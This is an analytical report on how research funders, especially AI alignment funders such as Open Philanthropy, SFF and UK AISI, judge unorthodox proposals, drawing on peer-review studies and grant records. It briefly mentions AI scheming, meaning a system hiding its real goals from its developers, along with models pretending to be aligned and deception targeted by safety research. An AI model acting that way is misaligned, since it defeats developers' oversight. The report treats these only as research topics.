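A larger comparison favors the reviewers. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 stimulus projects from across NIH with 9,866 regular projects that had answered the same funding announcements. The stimulus projects' most-cited papers had 9.9% fewer citations than those of the regular projects, or 13.8% fewer per dollar. Stimulus projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the most-cited 5%, and at least as likely to produce no papers.

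Park and colleagues also report that citation impact varied 18–25% more among regular projects. They conclude that NIH prefers riskier projects and that critics are wrong to call it risk-averse. But citation counts usually become more spread out as their average rises. If a group has more big successes and no more failures, its wider spread means it is a better group, and doesn't show that reviewers sought out risk.

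The gap in citations nearly disappeared when Park and colleagues adjusted for factors such as team size and past funding. Reviewers may therefore have been picking well-equipped laboratories more than good ideas. But this adjustment may go too far, because they measured team size by counting authors on a project's later papers, and a successful project tends to have more of them.

Neither comparison measured novelty, and neither included proposals that reviewers had rated poorly, such as ideas that most of a panel thought absurd. NIH staff also chose which runners-up to fund and had to spend the money quickly, which may have favored projects that were ready to start. The stimulus results show roughly what a funder gets by lowering its cutoff slightly.

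### Roughly right or too cautious

A defender of the reviewers can argue that their lower scores for novel work are accurate forecasts. Reviewers' scores predict citations, and especially exceptional papers, even after accounting for the applicant's record. When NIH funded projects further down its list, those projects were somewhat weaker. Average scores predicted later success even among rejected machine learning papers. Bold projects do well in the citation record partly because their worst failures are missing from it, and a reviewer who has watched many such projects fail may be taking those failures into account.

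The opposing case concerns proposals near the funding line, where scores hardly distinguish future breakthroughs from ordinary work and chance plays a large part. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* cites an Australian study in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. As far as the scores can show, a funder that chose the more novel of two proposals in this range would lose very little expected quality. It might gain a better chance of a hit, and later research would also benefit. Highly novel papers had 26% higher odds of being cited by a future hit than conventional papers with the same number of citations. The panels at Novo Nordisk instead slightly favored the conventional proposal when scores were equal.

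Both cases can be correct for different funders. If a funder wants good average results within a few years, the evidence suggests that its reviewers are doing a modest but useful job. If it wants rare breakthroughs and can absorb failures, a further penalty on novel proposals with competitive scores is hard to justify. We can't be very confident that either conclusion applies to proposals that score very badly, because there are almost no results from them. The closest evidence comes from the roughly 1% of grants in Li and Agha's sample that NIH funded despite scores in the worse half. Among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations, which suggests that staff had good reasons for their exceptions, but not that the proposals they rejected were equally good.

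### What citations miss

All of these studies rely heavily on citations, which are a poor guide to rare breakthroughs. Suppose novel grants produce breakthroughs twice as often as conventional ones, at two per 1,000 grants instead of one. A study would need about 23,500 grants of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Average citations are much easier to compare, but they could be the same for both groups despite the difference in breakthroughs.

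Short follow-up periods and doubts shared across a field can also hide the value of novel work, as in the ICLR test of golden tickets. Highly novel papers did best in other fields, so a funder that consulted only specialists in the work's own field before and after the award could judge the work unimportant both times.

Li and Agha say they would ideally have linked grants to health and survival, because citations may not capture NIH's goals. Citations are an even worse measure of AI safety research. A method that makes AI systems more capable could collect thousands of citations and leave the world less safe. Showing that a common test for dangerous behavior doesn't work could prevent an accident if a few developers stop relying on it, but other researchers may have little reason to cite the result.

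## How alignment funders choose and how unorthodox proposals have fared

Many alignment researchers depend on private philanthropies, few of which use a panel like NIH's. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview, estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as the other listed funders combined. Researchers who can't convince its staff have much less money to apply for elsewhere.

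### Calls judged by the funder's own staff

Coefficient Giving's staff usually find projects through their own research, and only sometimes through applications. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a traineeship on the team that includes pitching neglected projects to people who might take them on, interviewing outside experts and drafting sections of future calls for proposals. The outside experts advise, but the staff seem to make the decisions.

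The staff also choose the topics when they do invite applications. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas and warned that they were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with." The staff favored eight, including stress tests of current alignment methods and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. They set a high bar for three others and encouraged applicants who had a choice to avoid them. Those three were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, more transparent designs for language models, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence."

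An unorthodox agenda would fit best under conceptual work or moonshots. The staff wrote that perhaps none of the approaches now under discussion will be enough to align superintelligent systems. They therefore saw a need for new agendas, but they held them to a stricter standard. That can be reasonable, because in Sah and Stiglitz's model a funder should be stricter where few proposals are good, and a call for moonshots probably attracts many confused ones. But because the staff chose areas partly by what they already knew, an area's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is unpromising.

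The 21 areas do not include agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, handle uncertainty and think about itself. Researchers in this field could apply under one of the high-bar headings or propose something outside the list, but the staff said they would prioritize the listed areas.

The call was more favorable to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behavior. Some alignment researchers use the theory to study how a network's structure forms. The call invited theoretical work on how a model's internal structure develops during training, and did not set a high bar for it.

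The Transformative AI Fund, which opened in 2026, also has full-time staff but takes applications at any time on almost any topic in AI safety and governance. EA Funds, which runs it, argues that funders who start from their own view of what should exist will miss "projects nobody thought to ask for." It expects that a meaningful share of its best grants will go to projects it would not have known to request. The fund is too new to have results to test this. An open call also only helps unexpected ideas get submitted, and staff can still prefer familiar ones when they read the applications.

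### Calls judged by outside experts

The Alignment Project comes closest to conventional peer review. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched it in 2025 with money from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round. The institute received more than 800 applications, assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

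About one application in eight therefore passed the first stage, and six in ten of those passed the second. An unusual idea was much more likely to be rejected as a short expression of interest than by the board. UK AISI "particularly" welcomes proposals on its list of priority topics, but requires only that a proposal serve the project's objectives. According to fundsforNGOs, a website for grant seekers, each funder in the coalition scores the final applications by its own criteria, so an unusual proposal that one funder dislikes may appeal to another.

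At least one unorthodox agenda won funding. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Leading AI companies are building agents that pursue goals on a user's behalf. In LawZero's design, by contrast, one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The researchers hope this will reduce the risk of deception and hidden goals. Other winners included economists at Yale and MIT who will study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

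Expert reviewers evidently support unusual approaches at least sometimes. But Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in the world, and the economists who lead the other project hold named chairs. At the European Research Council, early-career applicants from top institutions were not penalized for a record of novel work, and reputation may have similarly protected these two projects. A stronger test would examine how the same reviewers treated comparable ideas from people they had never heard of.

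Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, also issues calls for proposals. Its latest, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), was for technical research that helps people understand, predict and control risks from frontier AI systems. That is broad enough to include theory, though it suits work on existing models better than work on idealized agents. The foundation does not seem to have published who judges the proposals or how it combines their opinions.

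### Letting individuals decide

At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), program directors choose the projects, much as they do at ARPA-E. Experts from inside and outside the agency evaluate the proposals against the same criteria, but only to inform the director. ARIA expects proposals to "spike", or to be strong on some criteria and weak on others. This should help a brilliant but shaky idea compete with one that is acceptable on every criterion. Proposals still have to answer a call for a particular program, so the director's freedom does little to help a research agenda that no program covers.

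Manifund, an online funding platform, gives regrantors even more freedom. They get budgets and decide independently how to spend them, and the platform publishes everything. A commenter on *Announcing Manifund Regrants* worried that some regrantors would be far better than others and that regrantors might not spend much of their money. NSF staff did leave most of their discretionary budget unspent. Manifund seems to have mostly avoided underspending, since it made 234 grants in 2025, although other donors on the platform probably funded some of them.

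The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a more elaborate system. Applicants normally have to win a "Speculation Grant" before they can enter the main round. Tallinn or an adviser chooses the "Speculators", who approve these grants from their own budgets. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, though the main round's judges can also add applications directly.

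Those people, called Recommenders, change from round to round. Each one estimates how valuable additional money would be to each project and revises these figures as the group talks. An algorithm then lets them take turns allocating money according to their own figures (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Tallinn decides how much to rely on each Recommender. In 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts.

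The earlier proposal with two 10s and three 4s lost when the funder averaged the scores, but under SFF's system the two reviewers who gave it 10s could pay for it from their own shares. The summary of Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) says that the results favored projects that at least one Recommender was excited about over projects that all of them agreed on. This resembles giving every panel member a golden ticket, except that a Recommender who spends heavily on one project has less for the others.

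Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, extends the system to several funders. According to *Lightcone Commons*, all funders and evaluators rank the projects in the order they would fund them, and those who want the same project split its cost. The plan would also drop the Speculation Grant requirement, so applicants would no longer need an early supporter to enter a round.

#### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

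The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the smaller contributors to Lightcone Commons' first round, has made more than 820 grants since it began in 2017 and is now closing. Its managers made grants part-time and spent most of their time running organizations or working on AI safety. The fund's outgoing lead argues in *Closing the LTFF* that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop the deep views that would most improve grants. The Transformative AI Fund, which takes over part of its role, has bet on full-time grantmaking.

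The outgoing lead also describes caution that came mostly from the fund's host rather than from reviewers. The host was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of the grants the lead found most exciting were legally complicated for the charity or put its reputation at risk, including grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy advocacy. Over time the lead adjusted which grants to consider to suit the charity's constraints. But these grants were unusual mainly in their legal form, and a very strange theory from a university laboratory would probably have caused less trouble.

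### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

Open Philanthropy's assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-documented judgment of an unorthodox alignment agenda. MIRI, a nonprofit, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013, mainly on agent foundations. It had little contact with universities and little hands-on experience with machine learning, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its work.

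In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for some of its best recent results and got five. The staff commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Four technical advisers also wrote reviews, among them Paul Christiano, who had worked on related problems for years, and Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

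The reviewers found the work nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. The advisers had the impression that the results together amounted to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The one clear exception was a paper on how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. A review that Open Philanthropy published alongside MIRI's replies called the project "high-risk-high-reward" because nobody could predict how far the methods would go in practice.

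The advisers also doubted that the agenda would matter much even if it succeeded. They agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call starts from the view that human-level AI could arrive within a decade through steady progress on current methods. This may help explain why agent foundations was not on its list.

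The reviewers may not have seen MIRI's strongest work. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favored work by newer employees, because its staff wanted to know what additional hires would contribute. The fifth result was on "logical induction", a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, because it was not yet written up and MIRI had asked the staff to keep it confidential.

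#### How much a lukewarm review proves

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had no time for long discussions with its researchers. If so, their verdict was weak evidence. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 20% chance of being valuable. The funder expects a reviewer to be unimpressed 80% of the time if the agenda is valuable and 90% of the time if it is not. After one unimpressed review, the chance that it is valuable is

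$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18,$$

which is almost unchanged. One enthusiastic review would raise it to 0.33. The trouble with this argument is that anyone can make it. If bad reviews never counted against an agenda whose supporters expected them, a funder would need some other way to find out that the agenda was failing.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they chose $500,000. They were unsure of their own assessment, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, was also the most optimistic. MIRI was less likely than most groups to find money elsewhere, and its pessimism about standard safety methods added some diversity to a small field. A panel that ranked proposals by a technical score would have left out most of these considerations and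 would probably have given MIRI nothing.

However, the grant doesn't clearly show that the staff favored unorthodox research. They also wanted to reward MIRI for explaining the alignment problem early on, for helping other researchers get started, and for the time its employees had spent on the review. They remained unconvinced that the research itself was valuable.

#### One enthusiastic reviewer

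A year later the staff recommended $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of the work on logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. The staff had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was nearly as excited about MIRI's research.

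The staff were still skeptical, based on the balance of their advisers' opinions, but they now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable." They had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so they worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

The staff gave one well-placed supporter more weight than several doubters, which an average of scores would not have done. How much one supporter should count depends on how many people the funder asked. In the example above, if eight reviewers judge independently, at least one will be enthusiastic 83% of the time for a valuable agenda and 57% of the time for a worthless one. Learning only that at least one of the eight was enthusiastic would raise the funder's estimate from 20% to 27%, compared with 33% if it had asked a single reviewer who was enthusiastic.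 Open Philanthropy had better evidence than this, because it knew who the reviewer was and because no outsider had reviewed the result in 2016.

#### Grants set by a committee

From 2019, an Open Philanthropy committee decided how much the funder should give MIRI. Staff had struggled to decide how much to give their largest grantees in effective altruism, and they hoped that involving more people would make the decisions less idiosyncratic. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisers read each organization's materials and discussed them. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organizations, and the members' allocations were averaged to set the final grants. Staff preferred averaging to a majority or consensus rule because it left more room for individual judgment.

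Averaging amounts of money favors controversial work more than averaging scores does. If one of five members would give an organization $5 million and the other four would give it nothing, it gets the average, $1 million. It would get nothing under a majority vote, or under a cutoff based on average scores if the four scored it low enough.

MIRI did well under this committee. It received a two-year grant of $2.65 million in 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and Open Philanthropy gave it another $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI (2020) expected the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. The two grants the committee set make up 71% of Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI.

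A committee can therefore be generous to an unorthodox agenda. But this one was a small group of people close to Open Philanthropy, and it divided money among organizations the staff already supported, so it never had to decide whether to risk funding an unknown applicant.

The committee ended in February 2022. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $14.76 million from Open Philanthropy. The four grants and a separate $150,000 for a training program account for almost all of it, so the support seems to have stopped with the 2020 grant. MIRI's second-largest donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a later evaluation of what its money achieved, so this case doesn't show whether the skeptics or the enthusiast judged the research better.

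### Agent foundations and singular learning theory at SFF

In 2025 SFF added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" to its group of 12 Recommenders. It allocated money alongside the human Recommenders, using the average of their valuations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists what each project got from the average and from each group of Recommenders, so readers can check how unusual agendas fared under averaging.

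| Project | Total recommended | From the average | Share from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $147,000 | 25% |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $30,000 | 12% |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two projects) | $244,000 | $40,000 | 16% |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | $22,000 | 16% |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $1,000 | Under 1% |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $0 | 0% |
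| All projects in the round | $34.33 million | $3.58 million | 10% |

The first four rows cover agent foundations or closely related research, and Timaeus works on singular learning theory. MIRI had by then shifted its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication, so its grant is not evidence of how funders view agent foundations.

If averaging hurt unorthodox research, these projects should have received less than the usual 10% of their money from the average. The agent foundations projects together received 19% of their money that way. Timaeus and MIRI received almost nothing from the average, but this was common, since 57 of the 88 listed projects received nothing from it. Three organizations received 42% of the money distributed by averaging, and the AI safety research group FAR AI received the most.

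These figures are only suggestive. Because the Recommenders take turns, an enthusiast may meet a project's needs before the average is applied. MIRI's zero could therefore reflect either a poor average opinion or sufficient funding from others. The list also omits every project that got nothing.

The Recommenders were also not typical of the field. Two of the 12, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI, where much of the research on agent foundations began. SFF and its funders draw up the list of people to invite, and an agenda that most alignment researchers reject may be popular with the people on that list.

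Who judged a project seems to have mattered more than the averaging. SFF divided the Recommenders into three tracks. Two had a special interest in freedom or fairness, but all three could fund any project. The three Recommenders in the Freedom Track gave MIRI $1,561,000. The six in the Main Track gave it $46,000, perhaps partly because Soares and Bourgon could not support their own organization, and the three in the Fairness Track gave it nothing. PIBBSS, which brings ideas from the study of biological and social systems into AI safety, got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the Main Track, and nothing from the Fairness Track or the average.

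#### When early supporters and Recommenders disagreed

Speculators had funded many of these projects before the Recommenders finished. They gave Wentworth $200,000 and Timaeus $70,000, and the Recommenders later endorsed a larger total for each. The remaining $206,000 for Timaeus was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors also gave. Matching brings back some of the need for broad support that SFF's system otherwise removes, because a project that only one Recommender likes may have trouble finding outside donors.

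By contrast, the Speculators gave the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $235,000, while the Recommenders would have given it only $85,000. This was the largest such gap in the round, and the closest example in these records of individuals making a grant that a later group thought too generous. Both amounts were forecasts made before anyone could judge the results, so the gap doesn't show that the Speculators were wrong.

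### Reasons for rejection and missing records

Open Philanthropy explained in unusual detail why it refused MIRI a larger grant in 2016. Its staff doubted the research, and they also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. A reviewer who saw only an anonymous proposal could not have considered the applicant's effect on the field.

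A grantmaker who doesn't need a panel's agreement can still reject ideas because they are hard to judge. The blogger Scott Alexander runs a grants program, not specific to alignment, with help from outside evaluators. In 2025 it turned down 612 of 654 applications. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that many of the ideas were great, but he sometimes couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting them. Other reasons were conflicts of interest, too little money and a poor fit with the program's philosophy. Any small funder that receives an unfamiliar alignment agenda would face the same limits on time and expertise.

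Applicants also complain about access and feedback. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) recounts a blogger's application to SFF's 2026 round. Liron Shapira, one of the Recommenders, had publicly offered to check whether applicants' descriptions were clear, and the blogger says his comments directly improved the application. The post argues that people outside the usual networks should not have to rely on one person's generosity for such help. It also praises the Mozilla Foundation for a rejection that gave the acceptance rate and described what the strongest applications had in common. This is one person's experience, but it suggests a problem with relying on individual discretion, since an applicant has to reach the right individual.

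No dataset of rejected alignment proposals appears to be public. SFF keeps applications and its evaluations of them confidential unless the applicant agrees to share them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff list access to private information about grantees and their results as an advantage of working there. This information helps them make decisions, but because it is private, outsiders can't check how well those decisions turned out. Outsiders therefore can't estimate a novelty penalty for alignment research as researchers have for the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

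Two partial records exist. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations that went beyond Tallinn's budget so that other donors can consider them, but it covers only work that the Recommenders wanted to support. Manifund publishes everything on its platform, so anyone can also read proposals that failed to raise money there. But these come only from people willing to apply in public, and a proposal may have failed because no regrantor read it.

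## What the evidence predicts for unorthodox alignment research

### How many awards a penalty would cost

The best starting estimate comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation's records. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals, and novel ones were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores. If novel alignment proposals faced the same penalty, about two fewer in every 100 would be funded.

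For any one applicant, luck matters much more than the novelty penalty. According to *Silicon Reviewers*, a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers. If a researcher submits five proposals and their chances are independent, she has a 70% chance of winning at least one grant at the foundation's average rate and a 66% chance with the full penalty. A penalty of this size would slow an unorthodox agenda slightly but could not shut it out of funding entirely.

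The true penalty could be larger, because the figure covers only what happened after reviewers had entered their scores. At Harvard, reviewers also gave novel work lower scores. For a proposal in the middle of the field, being one standard deviation more novel meant a drop of 7 percentile points by the smaller Harvard estimate and about 20 by the larger. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder supports the top 21.4%, about 17 of every 100 such proposals would be funded under the smaller estimate and about 9 under the larger.

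Unorthodoxy also differs from novelty. Agent foundations is more than a decade old and has its own vocabulary, so a measure based on new phrases might class many of its proposals as conventional. Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests that holding a minority view is itself a disadvantage, but none of the studies of funders measured unorthodoxy in this sense.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in alignment research. The Novo Nordisk penalty appeared after panel meetings, but much alignment funding is awarded without them. Some alignment funders also deliberately look for neglected work.

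The margin of error on the Novo Nordisk estimate runs from roughly zero to four fewer awards per 100. As a rough judgment, there is a 60% chance that unorthodox alignment proposals lose somewhere in that range when a panel compares them with others that have the same scores. Records showing that they win more often, or that they lose ten or more awards per 100, would count against this. A funder would need a great deal of data to find a two-point gap:

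$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.214 \times 0.786 \times 2.8^2}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}600$$

proposals of each kind, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The Alignment Project received a little over 800 applications in total. A ten-point gap would show up with about 210 of each, so an alignment funder could at least find out whether the penalty is large.

### Losses before anyone reads the proposal

An unorthodox idea may never reach reviewers because the funder's list of topics leaves it out or the researcher decides to propose something safer.

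Suppose 100 researchers have unorthodox ideas and a funding call covers the topics of 60 of them. If 70% of those 60 submit their real idea and the others submit a tamer one, reviewers see 42 unorthodox proposals. At the foundation's average success rate, nine would win, and a penalty of two percentage points would reduce that number by less than one. Without the topic list, reviewers would see 70 unorthodox proposals and about 15 would win.

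These proportions are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. The panel penalty at Novo Nordisk lowered novel proposals' chances by 7–9% in relative terms. A topic list that excluded one unorthodox researcher in ten would have a slightly larger effect.

The calculation overstates what a funder would gain by dropping its list, because the list and the review scores screen out some of the same proposals. MATS describes trainees at Coefficient Giving who both process incoming proposals and draft sections of future calls. UK AISI selects applications on both their strength and their fit with its priority areas. Staff who leave an agenda off the list because they doubt it would probably also score it low.

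Funders' topic lists and applicants' own caution probably remove more unorthodox alignment work than reviewers' scores do (about 65% likely). A survey of alignment researchers could show otherwise if it found that most of those with unorthodox ideas had submitted them somewhere and been turned down.

### Narrow and open calls at the US Air Force

The best evidence on topic lists comes from a US Air Force program that funds research by small companies. The program traditionally asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the open competitions with the traditional ones.

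Both kinds of competition used the same review process. Evaluators independently scored the technology, the team and the commercial potential, and the Air Force funded the proposals whose total was above a cutoff set by the budget. Companies just above and just below a cutoff should be nearly alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues used this comparison for 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award of this type, and followed the companies until early 2023. The table gives the effect of winning on the chance of each later outcome, in percentage points.

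| Later outcome | Winning a narrow topic | Winning an open topic |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | −8.6 (could be chance) | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | No clear effect | About +12 |
| Patent | Negative, weak evidence | +8.9 |
| Highly original patent | No clear effect | +7.0 |
| More small-business research awards | Positive, weak evidence | No clear effect |

Open awards had these effects despite being smaller, about $50,000 compared with $150,000. The estimates are imprecise. For military contracts, the reported p-value of 0.019 implies a plausible range of about 2 to 21 points.

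Open competitions also attracted companies that tended to be smaller and were more often based in technology hubs. Howell and colleagues checked in three ways whether this explained the results. The advantage of open awards remained after they adjusted for companies' age, size and technology. Among the narrow topics, winning increased patenting more when the topic was less specific. And among 507 companies that had applied to a narrow topic before trying an open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. These checks make it likely that openness itself helped.

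#### Does this apply to basic research?

The Air Force study measures how an award affects the company that wins it, not whether open calls fund more unorthodox ideas. Howell and colleagues think open awards worked partly because they let a company show investors that the military might buy something the company was already developing. Alignment research such as a theory of how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty has no such buyer. The study also followed companies rather than projects, so a winner's later contract could be for a different technology from the one the award funded.

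Evidence from basic research is less favorable to open calls. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that NIH has to offer a lot of money to draw scientists toward a chosen topic, but that these grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) compared the subjects of more than 90,000 NIH grants with those of the resulting papers. About 70% of the papers covered at least one research or disease category that the grant did not. Grants from targeted calls were slightly more likely to produce such papers, so naming a topic in advance did not seem to keep scientists from finding something else.

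NIH has recently moved toward open calls, cutting its active funding calls from more than 800 at the start of 2025 to fewer than 500 at the end. Lorsch (2026), in *NIH’s Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*, argues that narrow calls can limit researchers' freedom to propose novel or unexpected ideas. A simple before-and-after comparison can't test his claim, because NIH also changed how it chooses which applications to fund. In *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years*, a former NIH official defends targeted calls, arguing that individual investigators don't always see what research is needed, for instance when nobody is applying a promising approach to a particular problem.

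A topic list can therefore help unorthodox work if the funder includes such work on it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately focuses on areas that the institute thinks the AI safety community underrates. The institute also acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, and said it wanted to describe other areas in as much detail.

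Relying on one such call is risky for a researcher. When the institute announced its first winners, it expected to open another round in the summer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is now unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it plans other academic grants.

If an alignment funder replaced a narrow list with an open call, the share of unorthodox proposals would very probably rise (about 85%). The chance that the funded research would be better is lower, perhaps 55%, because the Air Force and NIH results support different conclusions. *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)* (Buck, 2022) recommends that funders deliberately vary their methods so that they can compare them. An alignment funder could run a narrow and an open call at the same time. If both attracted the same mix of proposals, the first prediction would be wrong.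 If independent judges later found the open call's projects no more useful, that would count against the second.

### What researchers choose to propose

Scientists don't easily change direction to suit a funding call. Using NIH data, Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in return for changing their research by 30%. The targeted competitions he studied set aside only about $2–3 million each. Winners moved toward the funder's topic, but the effect faded after four to five years.

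By this estimate, a narrow call mostly attracts people who already work near its topic. An established researcher with an unorthodox agenda would probably ignore the call rather than change the agenda to fit. The funder would then see few unorthodox proposals and might wrongly conclude that few such researchers exist.

Funders would find it easier to change what many alignment researchers work on than to redirect an NIH scientist with a laboratory. A young theorist who lives on one-year grants has no expensive equipment to abandon and needs the next grant to pay the rent. Franzoni and Veugelers cite studies in which scholars departed further from their earlier work after getting tenure, and in which doctoral students on grant-funded projects took fewer risks. Attitudes to risk that students picked up from their supervisors lasted ten years after training. Early caution in a young field could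 therefore persist long after money becomes easier to get.

The early-career scientists who did less novel work after the European Research Council rejected them are consistent with this. It is about 70% likely that rejected alignment researchers without secure jobs also move toward funders' listed topics, and do so more than those with secure jobs. If both groups changed topics to a similar degree, that would be evidence against this prediction, and would suggest that the researchers had changed their minds about the science or found the reviewers' criticism convincing.

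### How far biomedical findings about reviewers carry over

#### Few people can judge an unusual agenda

Franzoni and colleagues checked how well 16,636 evaluations at Novo Nordisk predicted publications, citations and attention outside academia. Scores were a strong predictor only when the reviewer knew the proposal's subject well. These reviewers' lowest scores were mostly accurate, but their highest scores were often far too optimistic. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions but predicted results no better than other reviewers.

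Results exist only for projects that won funding. Franzoni and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win but not how the research turns out. If that assumption is wrong, their estimates of how well specialists predict research outcomes may be wrong too.

An unorthodox alignment agenda may have only a handful of specialists, most of whom probably work on it. A funder should expect their reviews to be too enthusiastic, but excluding them to avoid conflicts of interest leaves only scores from outsiders, which may predict very little. A low score from a specialist is more informative, and a funder should usually take it seriously.

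#### Disagreement about what matters

Mario Capecchi's reviewers doubted that his method would work, and his results changed their minds. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether success would matter, which an early result can't settle.

A funder's assumptions can shape its instructions to applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which covered 21 research areas, asked anyone proposing a new moonshot to explain how the agenda would avoid or reduce scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers. A researcher who thought scheming was the wrong problem would have had to argue this in a 300-word opening statement.

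People who share the funder's general concern still disagreed about what belonged on its list. A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* liked many of the topics but thought very few dealt directly with building AI that does what its developer intends. They also did not expect much from the moonshots.

The earlier formula for a project's value, *V* = *u* × *p* × *q*, shows why this kind of dispute is hard to resolve. Suppose a supporter thinks success would be worth *u* = 100 and a doubter thinks it would be worth 2. Early results then raise the chance of success, *p* × *q*, from 10% to 50%. The project's value rises from 10 to 50 for the supporter, but only from 0.2 to 1 for the doubter. If the doubter funds nothing worth less than 5, technical progress can't change the decision, because even certain success would be worth only 2. Open Philanthropy's advisers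 had a similar doubt about MIRI's agenda.

In the Harvard contest, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. Alignment should be different because of disputes about premises, and reviewers' scores are about 70% likely to vary more for unorthodox alignment proposals than for conventional ones. Any funder that collects several scores per proposal could check this, and an equal spread would count against this prediction. Good early results should also do less to win over doubters of an unorthodox project than of a conventional one. This is less certain, perhaps 60%, because a good result can also persuade people that a question matters. The prediction would be wrong if unorthodox alignment projects won renewal as often as conventional ones with equally strong results.

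#### Standards of success and familiar names

Biomedical funders can compare reviewers' scores with citations or, ideally, with patients' health. Alignment researchers don't agree on an equivalent measure of success, so a reviewer who is wrong about an agenda may never find out. This probably makes a mistaken penalty on novel work last longer, but it also makes poor agendas harder to identify.

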